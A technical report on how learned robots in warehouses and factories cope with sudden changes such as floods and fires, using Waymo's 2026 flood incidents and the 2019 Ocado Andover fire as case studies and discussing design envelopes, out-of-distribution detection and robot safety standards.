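# Sudden unforeseen environmental change and the safety of learned robots in warehouses and factories

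## Background: what a robot is designed for and what lies outside it

Warehouses and factories use robots to carry, store and pick goods and to handle parts. A growing number are learned robots, whose perception or decisions come at least partly from models trained on data instead of rules written by engineers. The people who build and approve such a robot assume particular conditions, such as a dry floor, known lighting and aisles of a known width. A burst pipe, a fire or a collapsed rack can change those conditions within seconds. The robot may then fail to detect the change, misinterpret it, respond wrongly, or respond correctly but too late.

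There are now enough of these machines that rare events are likely somewhere in the fleet. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's umbrella body, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics. Wilkins reports in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (2026) that Amazon alone has passed one million. Wilkins also cites Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, who says that for a century most automation moved dangerous work away from people, whereas these robots work physically close to them.

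### The machines and what they learn

Most warehouse robots move things but don't grasp them. Only some thousands of Amazon's million robots are arms that can pick up goods or parcels, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). The mobile robots differ considerably in how freely they can move. Hercules, a low drive unit that brings whole shelves to workers, finds its position by reading a grid of encoded markers on the floor and uses a forward-facing 3D camera to tell people, shelves and other robots apart. Amazon allows only authorised specialists into the areas where it drives. Proteus doesn't need a fenced area like this because it finds its way with its own sensors, and engineers usually reserve the term "autonomous mobile robot" for such machines. For now, Proteus works only in dock areas at 25 US sites, where it moves carts weighing up to nearly 400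 kg. Its successor, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, will operate across warehouse floors and work out its own route, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

Grid robots run on top of a dense block of storage bins and lift bins out from above. They suit central sites where space is scarce, and *Order Retrieval in Compact Storage Systems* (2025) lists AutoStore, Ocado, Jungheinrich and Gebhardt among the suppliers. At Ocado, the British online grocery and technology company, a central system based on machine learning plans the robots' moves and contacts each robot ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. The robots pass one another at 8 m/s with less than 10 mm of clearance, which leaves little margin if the grid differs from the planner's model of it. Amazon is also moving toward learned models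 that cover a whole fleet, in its case on open floors. Amazon Robotics's *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of its robots, and tests how well they predict a fleet's movement.

Robot arms depend on learning most heavily because the goods they handle vary so much. Ocado Group gives this as its reason for abandoning the rigid programming that other industries use, and it now has learned picking arms at 14 of its fulfilment centres. The gain from learning can be modest. Amazon's Robin arm, which sorts parcels, uses a model trained on records of real grasps to predict which grasp will hold. It succeeds 93.73% of the time, against 92.28% for the older strategy. Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch that reaches into crowded shelves, completed 4,690 of 5,157 attempted extractions in early 2025, or 90.9%. A person took over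 about 19% of requests because the robot could not find a plan. 虎嗅网 reasonably treats these failures as a problem of efficiency, since a failed pick mostly means an extra trip for the shelf. However, these failure rates are for ordinary conditions, without hazards such as floods or fires.

Legged robots can climb stairs and step over obstacles that stop a wheel. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Physical AI* and describe walking controllers that learn in simulation and then infer the terrain from the recent history of the joints. They also report that some legged robots estimate how their body is moving by assuming that a foot on the ground stays still. A serious slip, such as on a wet floor, makes that estimate wrong just when the robot needs it.

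The learned functions include recognising objects, choosing a grasp, predicting traffic and producing a gait. Few robots are learned end to end. Gao and colleagues note that one model can perform several functions, or engineers can divide them between learned and conventional components. Anyone assessing a robot has to find out which functions are learned from data, because only those have a training set whose limits matter.

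### The design envelope

The design envelope is the set of conditions for which a robot was designed and approved. Standards often call it the operational design domain, a term from automated driving. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* generalises the driving definition to the operating conditions, including all relevant entities, in which an AI system "is specifically designed to function". For a mobile robot, those conditions might include the absence of people, hazardous substances or other machines from the work area.

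Parts of a robot's operating envelope are easy to state and check. Ocado Intelligent Automation (2025), which sells Ocado's technology to other companies, specifies its picking arm for 0 to 45°C, 20 to 80% humidity and a payload of 1.5 kg. A remote human pilot handles rare exceptions. Temperature and humidity can be checked with a thermometer and a hygrometer. Much of what a mobile robot relies on is harder to quantify, such as how the floor reflects light, how well wheels grip it, or what might be lying in an aisle.

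An envelope marks the limit of the evidence about a robot, which may differ from the limit of its abilities. A robot that rolls into a puddle may cope perfectly well, but nobody has shown that it will. A wider envelope also tends to permit less automation. Fraunhofer points out that driverless subway trains and caged robots can be highly automated because their surroundings are so restricted, while very open surroundings generally permit only lower levels. The new Proteus is an attempt to combine a larger working area with more decisions left to the machine.

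### The world, the envelope and the learned part

A training set never covers a design envelope completely. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, represent the problem as nested sets. The largest, W, contains all the data the system could encounter in the real world. W contains C, the design envelope, and C contains M, the part of the envelope that the trained model represents. M has holes, labelled B, where the model gives wrong answers even though it had the data to learn from. Their examples involve traffic signs, but each gap has a warehouse counterpart.

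The first example is a robot approved for dry concrete. Three centimetres of moving water on the floor lies in W but outside C. No one claimed that the robot could handle it, and the safety argument does not apply. More training alone would not fix this, because someone would also have to widen the envelope and produce evidence for the wider envelope. Until then, the site needs a way to keep the robot out of the water or bring the robot to a safe condition.

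Suppose the envelope expressly includes pallets wrapped in clear film, but the training images contain only a handful. Such a pallet lies inside C and outside M. This gap comes from the data, and collecting more of the right data narrows it. Its effects can be large. Gao and colleagues report that depth cameras often fail on transparent objects, and that a method for reconstructing the missing depth raised a two-fingered gripper's success rate on such objects from 12% to 72%. They also describe Dex-Net 3.0, a model for suction grippers, whose success rate fell from 98% on basic objects to 58% on deliberately awkward ones. Its designers had assumed that objects would be rigid and nonporous, an assumption that soggy cardboard violates.

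The holes in M are harder to find. For example, a model trained on thousands of pictures of forklifts, and chosen because it had the best average score, might still fail to detect lowered forks seen end-on, because a few missed forks barely change the average. The fault is in the model's structure or its training, and more pictures of the same kind may not help. The scene also looks ordinary, so comparing it with the training data may not reveal the problem.

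Hodge and colleagues call data out-of-distribution when they are unlike the data that a model learned from, so that the model's measured accuracy no longer applies. This broad definition also covers the holes in M, so a clear-film pallet can be out-of-distribution for the model while remaining within the envelope. The distinction matters in an investigation because an accident with that pallet contradicts a claim the developer made, whereas nobody claimed that the robot would be safe in the flood.

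A weakness of this picture is that no one can draw the boundary of M, which exists only implicitly in the model's parameters, although an engineer can write down the boundary of C at least roughly. Extending C is also much quicker than extending M to cover it. If a company rewrites C to cover a whole warehouse instead of just its docks and M grows more slowly, the part of C outside M gets bigger, even though the robot is no worse at anything it did before.

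### Sudden change, and what counts as unforeseen

Conditions can also move gradually outside those a robot was designed for. A camera mounting loosens over months and the images begin to shake, or traffic polishes the floor until wheels grip it less well. This drift can cause accidents, but measurements worsen gradually, so maintenance staff or developers have time to act. A sudden change may give the robot only seconds between the first sign and the harm, and it tends to affect every robot in the area at once.

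Statisticians describe such changes by what stays the same. Let *x* be what the robot observes and *y* the correct interpretation. In a covariate shift, the distribution of observations p(*x*) changes while the relation p(*y*|*x*) holds. For example, spray in the air makes a person look blurred, but the blurred shape is still a person. In a concept shift, p(*y*|*x*) changes while p(*x*) stays the same, as when a glossy patch on the floor used to mean sealed concrete and now means water. For robots that learn by trial and error, Hodge and colleagues add shifts in the dynamics of the environment, such as a change in the coefficient of friction at the tyres, which gives the same brake command a different result.

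A burst pipe can cause all of these together. The change in friction is probably the most treacherous, because a thin film of clear water may leave the camera image looking normal even though the robot will no longer stop as it predicts. A developer who tests only for strange images would miss this change.

Designers can foresee a sudden change. For example, they may have listed a carton falling into an aisle and given the robot a tested response to it. They may also have listed a burst sprinkler main, then removed it from the list because they judged it too unlikely or assumed that someone would close the valve in time. If the main bursts and their judgement proves wrong, they identified the hazard but misjudged it. They may never have thought of the water reaching a pallet of clay cat litter and turning it into a slippery paste across the aisle.

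In this report, an unforeseen change is one that the designers did not list, or listed and wrongly dismissed. The burst main and the cat litter both qualify, but the carton does not. When designers dismiss a hazard, as with the burst main, they leave a written reason that a reviewer can find and challenge. There is no such record for the cat litter paste, so either someone has to go looking for it or the robot needs protection that works without knowing the cause. A change can also be outside the envelope without being unforeseen. A fire is outside the envelope of almost any warehouse robot, yet a site can plan for one in detail.

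### The four steps a robot must complete in time

To avoid causing harm, a robot has to sense the change, recognise what it means, choose a response and carry it out. Hodge and colleagues call this sequence Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. Sensors encode the surroundings as data. Perception components turn the data into things the system can reason about, such as "person" or "blocked aisle". Planning components predict possible futures and select an action, which low-level controllers execute. In this scheme, the learned models are used in the Understand and Decide steps.

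Water on a warehouse floor can defeat the robot at any of the four:

- A laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor does not register a shallow pool at all.
- A camera records the pool, but the perception model labels it as a reflection.
- The robot recognises water and chooses to stop where it stands, in the path of people who are leaving the building.
- The robot chooses to reverse out of the aisle, and its wheels spin.

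Good performance elsewhere in the sequence does not make up for one of these failures. Even excellent recognition cannot identify a pool that the sensor never captured, and the robot cannot carry out a correct plan without grip. The robot can then no longer avoid the harm unless something outside the sequence intervenes, such as a separate protective device or a person.

The steps also share one budget of time. If they run one after another, the robot avoids harm only when

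*t*(sense) + *t*(recognise) + *t*(choose) + *t*(carry out) < *t*(harm),

where *t*(harm) is the time from the first detectable sign to the moment when harm occurs. The world keeps moving while the robot computes. Gao and colleagues point out that a target which was geometrically correct when the robot chose it can be out of date before the robot reaches it. Some systems save time by executing one action while they compute the next, but then they need a rule for when fresh observations should cancel an action already under way. Without such a rule, a robot may spend the first moments of an emergency finishing a plan that it made for a dry floor. The same survey concludes that detection alone cannot prevent harm unless a timely and feasible intervention follows it. A developer who reports only how accurately a robot spots anomalies has therefore answered a fairly small part of the question.

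### An invented site for later calculations

Some arguments in later sections use numbers from one invented warehouse. It has 100 mobile robots in 10 aisles. The robots have a top speed of 2 m/s and operate 20 hours a day in three shifts. In the example, a sprinkler main bursts over one aisle.

These figures are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and describe no real site. The fleet accumulates 2,000 robot-hours a day, or 730,000 a year running every day, so an event that happens once in a million robot-hours would occur about every 16 months. If the robots are spread evenly, ten are in the affected aisle when the pipe bursts. Each robot at top speed travels 2 metres for every second it spends sensing, recognising and choosing, before it starts to brake.

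## Two documented failures: a flooded road and a burning warehouse

In April 2026 a driverless taxi in Texas detected floodwater and drove into it. In February 2019 a fire destroyed an automated grocery warehouse in Andover, in southern England, after the building's detection system missed it. The official records of both events are detailed enough to work out, at least roughly, which of the four steps (sense, recognise, choose, carry out) went wrong.

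Neither event involved a flood among warehouse robots. The taxi is a road vehicle, so it moves faster and in far more open surroundings than a robot in a warehouse aisle. The Andover fire began with an electrical fault while a robot was charging, and the official reports contain no evidence that a learned model failed. The fire is included because it shows how the systems and people in a heavily automated building used up the time they had.

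### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The best account is the one Waymo had to give to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo did not name the city in the filing, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone. SFist (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the car ended up in a creek.

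On this account, the sensors captured the water and the perception software recognised it as a possible hazard, but the car chose the wrong response. It then carried out that choice correctly and drove into the flood. Waymo defines the defect in the same way, saying that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such a hazard.

The word "potentially" complicates this diagnosis a little. If the software estimated a near-100 per cent chance that the water was too deep, the rule for choosing a response was bad. If it estimated a chance of a few per cent, recognition was weak as well, perhaps because a camera records the surface of water and not its depth. In its filing, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders can't tell which it was. The technology news site The Next Web says the decision system had no hard-stop condition for water in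 the car's path, which is plausible but not confirmed by the filing.

Even with weak recognition, driving on was probably the wrong choice. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep. Suppose that a needless stop costs 1 unit and that driving into deep water costs 1,000. Stopping is then better whenever

1,000*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. These costs are invented, and a sudden stop on a fast road can itself cause a collision. But if a needless stop were fifty times as costly, the threshold would still be only about 5%. Slowing down makes sense as a way to gain time for a better look, provided that the car decides again before its wheels reach the water.

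Waymo did not give the time of day, speed or distance, so nobody can reconstruct the event to the second. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres per second. However, Waymo said that the car did not stop, not that it braked too late, which suggests that lack of time was not the problem. Faster perception would not have helped much.

### What the recall changed

On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooded higher-speed roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them, so it could apply the restriction to every car at once.

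The restriction consisted of weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, meant to keep cars from reaching floodwater. Waymo may well have sent the new maps over the air, but the filing describes no change in how a car responds once it meets deep water. Electrek (2026) is therefore misleading about the interim remedy when it describes the recall as an over-the-air software update, similar to a smartphone patch. As far as the filing shows, a car that reached the same flood the next morning would have slowed and driven on as before. In terms of the nested sets introduced earlier, Waymo shrank C, the design envelope, and left M, the part that the model represents, unchanged.

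There is a good case for doing this first, because a company can redraw a map in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model and testing a new response to water could take months while the cars stayed on the road with a known defect. The drawback is lost service. Traffic Technology Today reports that Waymo paused all its operations in San Antonio after the event, its longest stoppage there up to that point. The approach also depends on somebody knowing that the excluded conditions are coming, so excluding floods doesn't protect a car that is already driving when the street fills with water.

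Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. On 11 May NHTSA replied with a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listing the remedy as not supplied and requiring an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since issued a final remedy for flooding. It did finish one for a later recall, about cars entering construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had that software by 29 June. Two more recalls in November covered the whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they concern closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

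### Atlanta, 20 May: water before the warning

A month after the San Antonio event, a storm in Atlanta tested the restriction. Waymo told *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that one of its cars needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. It suspended service in the city. The company said the streets flooded before a flash-flood advisory went out. It added that National Weather Service alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, so the other inputs evidently did not give enough warning either.

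An AJC videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in one of the cars, and her account is more useful for diagnosis than the company's. A 20-minute trip took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. It got out by itself after five to ten minutes.
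- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, although other cars were getting through more easily on the left. An agent reversed it out again.

These look like different faults. Pulling over was a reasonable response to a storm, but the car did not establish that the place it was heading for was safer than the road. Unlike the San Antonio car, it didn't slow down on the flooded road, so it either failed to sense the water or failed to recognise it in time. Knudsen said she was surprised that the car "was not able to sense the water that was ahead". A passenger can't tell whether a sensor missed the water or a model misclassified it as wet asphalt. The repair would require another sensor in the first case and more or better training data in the second. Under the bridge, the car either misjudged the depths of the two lanes or chose badly between them. It apparently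 made no use of the other cars' movement, which was evidence about depth.

The Next Web concluded that Waymo's update "was not enough to prevent the Atlanta incident", and counted five cities where the company had paused service. The conclusion is true, but the update was a restriction that relied on advance warning, not training to stop for water. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, and AJC gives no speed limits for the places where Knudsen's car got stuck, so the restriction may not have applied there. When no warning came, the cars had to rely on their own perception and decision-making, which had not changed since April as far as anyone outside Waymo knows.

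### San Francisco, 18 November: stopping in the way

Stopping at the water would have saved the San Antonio car, but it can be the wrong choice on a street with other traffic. Traffic Technology Today describes a Waymo car that stalled because of water on a road in Austin in early May, while human drivers passed easily in the next lane.

A worse case occurred in San Francisco in November. By about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. The woman who filmed it said the blocked lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Other drivers "had to veer into deeper water to weave around it", according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars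 Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

This car detected the water, treated it as a hazard and stopped before reaching it. A test that checked only whether the car drove into a flood would have passed it. But the car's decision did not account for how stopping would affect other people, and it increased their exposure to the water. A warehouse robot that halts in the only dry aisle during an evacuation would endanger others in the same way.

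The November stops are weak evidence that Waymo had quietly fixed the April defect. The defect concerned higher-speed roads, the Austin car had already stopped for water in May, and the cars may always have behaved this way on city streets.

The car's remaining fallback was remote human help, which many cars needed at once on the day of the storm. In a post on X cited by Barmann, one passenger said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling. Another rider told the *Chronicle* that she was passed between three specialists, who took half an hour to move her car to the right-hand lane. The *Chronicle* also reported that 1,600 Waymo cars had stalled during a power cut the previous year because they needed a human operator's confirmation before crossing junctions with dead traffic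 lights. Hundreds of requests overwhelmed the operators.

A flood or a power cut causes many exceptions at once, but a company that plans its remote staffing around ordinary, rare exceptions will assume that they happen separately. In the hypothetical warehouse, ten robots are in the aisle when the water main bursts. If each needs half an hour of one operator's attention, as the car in San Francisco did, a single operator will take five hours to clear the aisle.

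Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before stopping them altogether. Notice of the pause appeared in the app shortly after 11, about 40 minutes after the car on Oak Street had stopped. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car elsewhere in the city. The register relies on press reports for that day and has no regulator's document yet, so the internal causes are less certain here than for San Antonio.

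Five days later, with more heavy rain and unusually high tides forecast, Waymo stopped service earlier. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports the agreement with the city, and *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) gives a start time of 4 a.m., with no end date. A car parked before the rain arrives doesn't have to recognise a flood. This safety measure is hard to improve on for a hazard that can be forecast, but it leaves passengers without the service.

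### Andover, 5 February 2019

Ocado's warehouse in Andover used grid robots. The local fire service reviewed the fire there using Ocado's CCTV footage, so the sequence of events is known almost to the minute. The times below come from Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), which gives two round intervals of 30 minutes for the delay before the emergency call and no clock time for the call.

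| Time | Minutes from ignition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | 0 | Electrical arcing while a robot charges starts a fire |
| 02:15 | 34 | An engineer sees the fire; the automatic detection system has missed it |
| 02:26 | 45 | The sprinklers operate |
| Not stated | Not stated | Staff switch the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 02:45 | About 60 | Staff call the fire service |

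More than half of that hour passed before anyone noticed the fire. The warehouse had an air-sampling system meant to give early warning by testing the air for signs of fire. It did not detect the fire, and the Authority doesn't explain why. Responses that depended on its alarm could not start, and the fire burned and spread for about half an hour until a person happened to see it.

Once the engineer had seen the flames, staff didn't need better sensors to know that the building was on fire, and the rest of the hour depended on their decisions. They tried to deal with the fire themselves before calling for help. The sprinklers came on 11 minutes after the discovery, but people then switched them off for five minutes. The Authority found that the fire grew significantly in that time. It doesn't give the staff's reasons or mention any interlock that might have stopped them. They may have believed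 that the fire was out, since they turned the water back on after establishing that it was not.

The staff's options had narrowed before they knew anything was wrong. The sprinklers were meant to hold a fire in check until firefighters arrived, but no firefighters were on their way. The layout also made the last step, carrying out the response, very difficult. Each of the two grids measured about 120 by 80 metres and was 6 metres high, with no aisles between the bins and no access for people. A fire in the middle of a grid would be about 40 metres from the nearest edge. The Authority described the fire as deep-seated and impossible to reach. Crews from seven fire services fought it over four days, residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss.

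Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's follow-up paper two months later, *Presentation* (2019), seems to take a different view. It repeats that the late call and the switched-off sprinklers contributed to the fire, but also finds it "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented". The two views are compatible if the later one means that firefighters could not have saved the building after such a late call. Neither paper establishes what an alarm at 01:45 would have achieved. The Authority also had an interest in both findings, since it used the first paper to reaffirm its policy in favour of sprinklers and assessed the conduct of its own fire service in the second. The judgements about what could have happened deserve more caution than the times, which are reliable because they rest on video.

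The papers also give different figures for the number of robots, over 500 in July and over 1,000 in September. The Authority doesn't explain the difference, but the diagnosis is the same with either figure. It matters more whether robots kept moving among the firefighters, as the press claimed. Neither official paper mentions this, even though the reviewers had the CCTV footage, so it remains unconfirmed. If true, it would be the detail most relevant to robot safety, because it would mean the site had no effective way to stop its robots before people entered.

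None of the failures in the table was in a robot's perception or decisions. A robot's charging fault may have started the fire, but the later failures were in a smoke detector and in how people responded. A safety assessment that looked only at how well the robots recognise objects and plan their routes would have missed all of them.

### Foreseen hazards, wrong assumptions

Neither the flood nor the fire quite fits the earlier definition of an unforeseen change, because in both cases someone had identified the hazard and prepared a response. Waymo's cars already had software that could detect water too deep to cross, and the company described its restrictions of 20 April as "additional", which suggests that it had some before. Ocado's building had fire detection and sprinklers.

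They seem to have missed the conditions under which the response would fail. Waymo's interim restriction relied on signs of a flood appearing in the weather data. The protection at Andover relied on a fire producing something the air sampling could detect, on staff calling for help promptly and on nobody turning off the water. Reviewers who asked only whether fire had been considered could truthfully have been told yes. The official papers don't include the original hazard analyses, so someone may have raised these points and been overruled.

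The assumption about weather matters most for a warehouse, where water is as likely to come from a pipe as from rain. AJC asked Waymo how one of its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a broken water main, but the company did not answer.

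## Writing down the design envelope, and what standards and law require

Someone ordering robots for the invented warehouse might describe it to the supplier as a dry, well-lit building with good wireless coverage, where trained staff work near the robots. Nobody would object to this description, but an engineer couldn't check it because it doesn't specify how much water makes a floor wet, or who would notice. Waymo's restriction and Ocado's fire protection both relied on assumptions of this kind.

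### Turning a description into checkable assumptions

An engineer can check an assumption once it is written down with a quantity, a limit, a way to observe the quantity, a response for when the limit is crossed, and an owner. The owner is the person who must act when the assumption fails and who approves any change to it. A department makes a poor owner because no particular person in it is responsible for responding when the assumption fails at night.

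The rows below are for the invented site. All the limits are illustrative, and the responses are provisional until someone has analysed whether slowing or stopping is safe in each place.

| Quantity | Limit | How the site observes it | Response when it fails | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor grip (friction coefficient at the tyres) | At least 0.5 | Wheel slip whenever a robot brakes; monthly floor test | Robots in that aisle slow to 0.5 m/s; a second slip closes the aisle | Facilities manager |
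| Standing water in a driving lane | None | Leak sensors at low points; flow switch on the sprinkler main | No new robots enter; robots inside begin the wet-floor fallback | Facilities manager |
| Light and smoke at camera height | 150 to 2,000 lux; no smoke | Light sensor on each robot; fire alarm; laser echoes from empty air | Poor light: slow to 0.5 m/s. Smoke: begin the fire fallback | Fire safety officer |
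| Network (time since the last valid message) | At most 0.5 s | Timer on each robot | The robot drops the fleet's plan and begins a fallback using its own sensors | IT manager |
| Obstacle types | Only objects on a tested list enter the aisles | Check of new goods on arrival; bumper contacts; staff reports | The item stays out of robot aisles until someone tests it | Goods-in supervisor |
| Where people may be | Picking stations and marked crossings; anywhere during an alarm | Gate switches; scanners on the robots | Robots in that aisle slow to 0.5 m/s and give way | Shift supervisor |

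The grip limit comes from the brakes and not from a survey of the floor. Suppose each robot must be able to stop from its top speed *v* of 2 m/s within a distance *d* of 1 metre. It then needs a deceleration of

*a* = *v*² / 2*d* = 2 m/s².

If the braked wheels carry a fraction *f* of the robot's weight, the friction coefficient must be at least

*μ* = *a* / (*f* × *g*),

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². With half the weight on the braked wheels this gives 0.41, which the table rounds up to 0.5 to allow for worn tyres. If the operator later raises the top speed to 2.5 m/s and keeps the same stopping distance, the robots need 0.64. The row is then wrong although the floor hasn't changed, so the record should include the calculation behind each limit.

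A robot can measure grip only when it brakes or accelerates, so the first robot to reach a newly wet patch can't detect the loss of grip until it is already on it. Standing water therefore has its own row, with sensors that can react before a robot arrives. But leak sensors respond only to water. The clay cat litter paste from the background section might never reach one, and only the grip measurement would detect it.

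The network row allows half a second because a robot at top speed covers a metre in that time. Leak sensors may well report over the same network, and a burst main could disable both. If a leak sensor stops reporting, the fleet controller should therefore respond as if the sensor had detected water.

The row for obstacle types is the hardest to observe because a robot can't report an object it has failed to detect. New obstacles have to be checked for elsewhere, for example at the loading dock when a supplier changes its packaging and the new pallets arrive. The row for people needed an exception for evacuations, when a rule that keeps people out of the aisles would fail and a robot relying on it could do the most harm.

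### York's method for choosing the details

Six rows are manageable, but a conscientious engineer could go on to list every colour of carton and every type of shoe. At the University of York, Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to decide which details to include. They define the context of safe operation by three elements:

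- The operational domain model contains the surroundings that the machine must deal with safely, along with operating hours and any prohibited areas.
- The operating scenarios are the actions and events involved in its tasks.
- The autonomous capabilities are what it can sense, understand, decide and do by itself.

An engineer has to analyse the elements together. Osborne and Hawkins give the example of an airport shuttle whose front laser sensor fails. The danger depends on whether the shuttle is crossing a junction or passing pedestrians, and on what its other sensors can do. In the invented warehouse, a wet floor is likewise much more dangerous when a robot is approaching a crossing at 2 m/s than when it is parked at a charger.

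The method starts with a deliberately coarse model, with categories such as "static objects" and "dynamic objects", and adds detail only when a safety analysis shows it is needed. In each cycle, designers make a design decision, update the three elements, analyse safety and revise the safety requirements. Choosing a camera or a tyre starts another cycle, because it can change which conditions are dangerous.

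Osborne and Hawkins applied this to a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Their first model contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. They then identified objects that the available sensors might miss, and tested a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container under different lighting. No single sensor detected all three in every condition. They concluded that the robot needed both its laser scanner and a 3D point cloud in darkness. They could then list the specific objects that were hard to detect and the equipment that had to be working, instead of writing a general entry for office furniture.

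They also define a reduced domain, in which the robot may continue with restrictions. For example, light at or below 11 lux together with a lighting failure becomes unsafe if the infrared camera has also failed, because the robot is then effectively blind. A single limit, like the 150 lux in the table above, can't express this. A better row would give one limit for when all sensors work and a stricter one for when a sensor has failed.

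If the robot used 11 lux as the threshold for both slowing down and returning to normal speed, passing clouds could make it switch repeatedly between the two. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for returning to normal, perhaps 15 lux in this case. Osborne and Hawkins add that a monitor should confirm that the robot has slowed down, since the command to slow may fail.

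Their most useful advice for sudden change is to monitor the condition that causes the danger rather than the event behind it. Rain matters because it obscures sensors and makes surfaces slippery, so they would monitor obscured sensors and loss of friction. This covers causes that nobody listed, including the cat litter, but it gives less warning. A flow switch on the sprinkler main can trip before any water reaches a wheel, whereas a friction monitor detects nothing until a tyre slips, so a warehouse should have both.

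The evidence for the method is thin. Osborne and Hawkins applied it to only one system, built the models by hand, and acknowledge that it has not yet been integrated with ordinary safety engineering. They also didn't compare it with another method, so the office robot example shows that the process can be carried out, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods.

### The published envelope of a logistics robot

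Companies rarely publish a robot's design envelope. One exception is *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), which describes a robot that carries shelves and goods to picking stations around the clock. Gianpiero Negri heads Amazon Robotics' centre for robot safety and spoke at a workshop at MIT in March 2026. He doesn't name a product, and he calls the framework a proposal still in development.

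| Parameter | Stated value |
|---|---|
| Environment | Indoor warehouse with a structured layout |
| Speed | 0 to 2.0 m/s, nominally 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Laser scanner | 360°, 30 scans a second, nominal range 25 m |
| Colour and depth camera | 30 frames a second, facing forward |
| Lighting | 1,000 to 10,000 lux |
| People | Always present: pickers, maintenance staff, supervisors |
| Fleet density | At most 40 robots per zone |
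| Computing | On board; safety does not depend on the cloud |

Several of these entries are easy to check, and the row for people is cautious because it allows for somebody being nearby at any moment. But the table has no row for floor grip, water or smoke, so anyone who had only this list could not tell whether a wet floor was inside the envelope. A slide has limited space, and Amazon may have a longer list internally.

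The lighting row specifies brightness, which may be the wrong quantity. In one of Negri's own scenarios, the colour temperature of the lights shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, a bluer white, and the perception model's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, more than quadrupling its error rate. The brightness could stay between 1,000 and 10,000 lux throughout.

The fleet density limit of 40 robots also looks doubtful. In another scenario, a system designed for 20 robots has 50, and its processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Negri doesn't reconcile the design figure with the limit. If the delay starts to grow soon after the twentieth robot, a zone could comply with the limit and still react too slowly.

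The table lists limits but not how to observe them, how to respond when they are exceeded, or who is responsible for them. Negri acknowledges that his baseline robot has no way to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as unusual lighting, or to slow down in proportion to risk. He uses this baseline to work out the requirements for a new supervisory component, which he describes as watching for unfamiliar data, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors. His list doesn't include floor grip, so a thin film of clear water could still go unnoticed.

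### What the robot standards cover

Following a standard is usually voluntary. But in the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a standard officially cited under a law, authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The scope of a standard therefore affects which hazards get a detailed, agreed set of rules.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers driverless industrial trucks in ISO 3691-4, which Negri lists as relevant to his mobile robot. In the current edition, ISO (2023) says that the condition of the operating zone "has a significant effect" on safe operation, and includes an annex on preparing the zone. This helps warehouses because it makes the floor and aisles part of the safety problem. But a draft of that edition, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification*, gives no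 requirements for the additional hazards of "severe conditions".

The standard's examples of severe conditions are extreme climates, freezers and strong magnetic fields. A buyer would know about most of these before ordering a robot. A burst water main in an ordinary warehouse is not clearly the same kind of condition, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies. Even if it does, the manufacturer must still assess the hazard, but without guidance from this standard.

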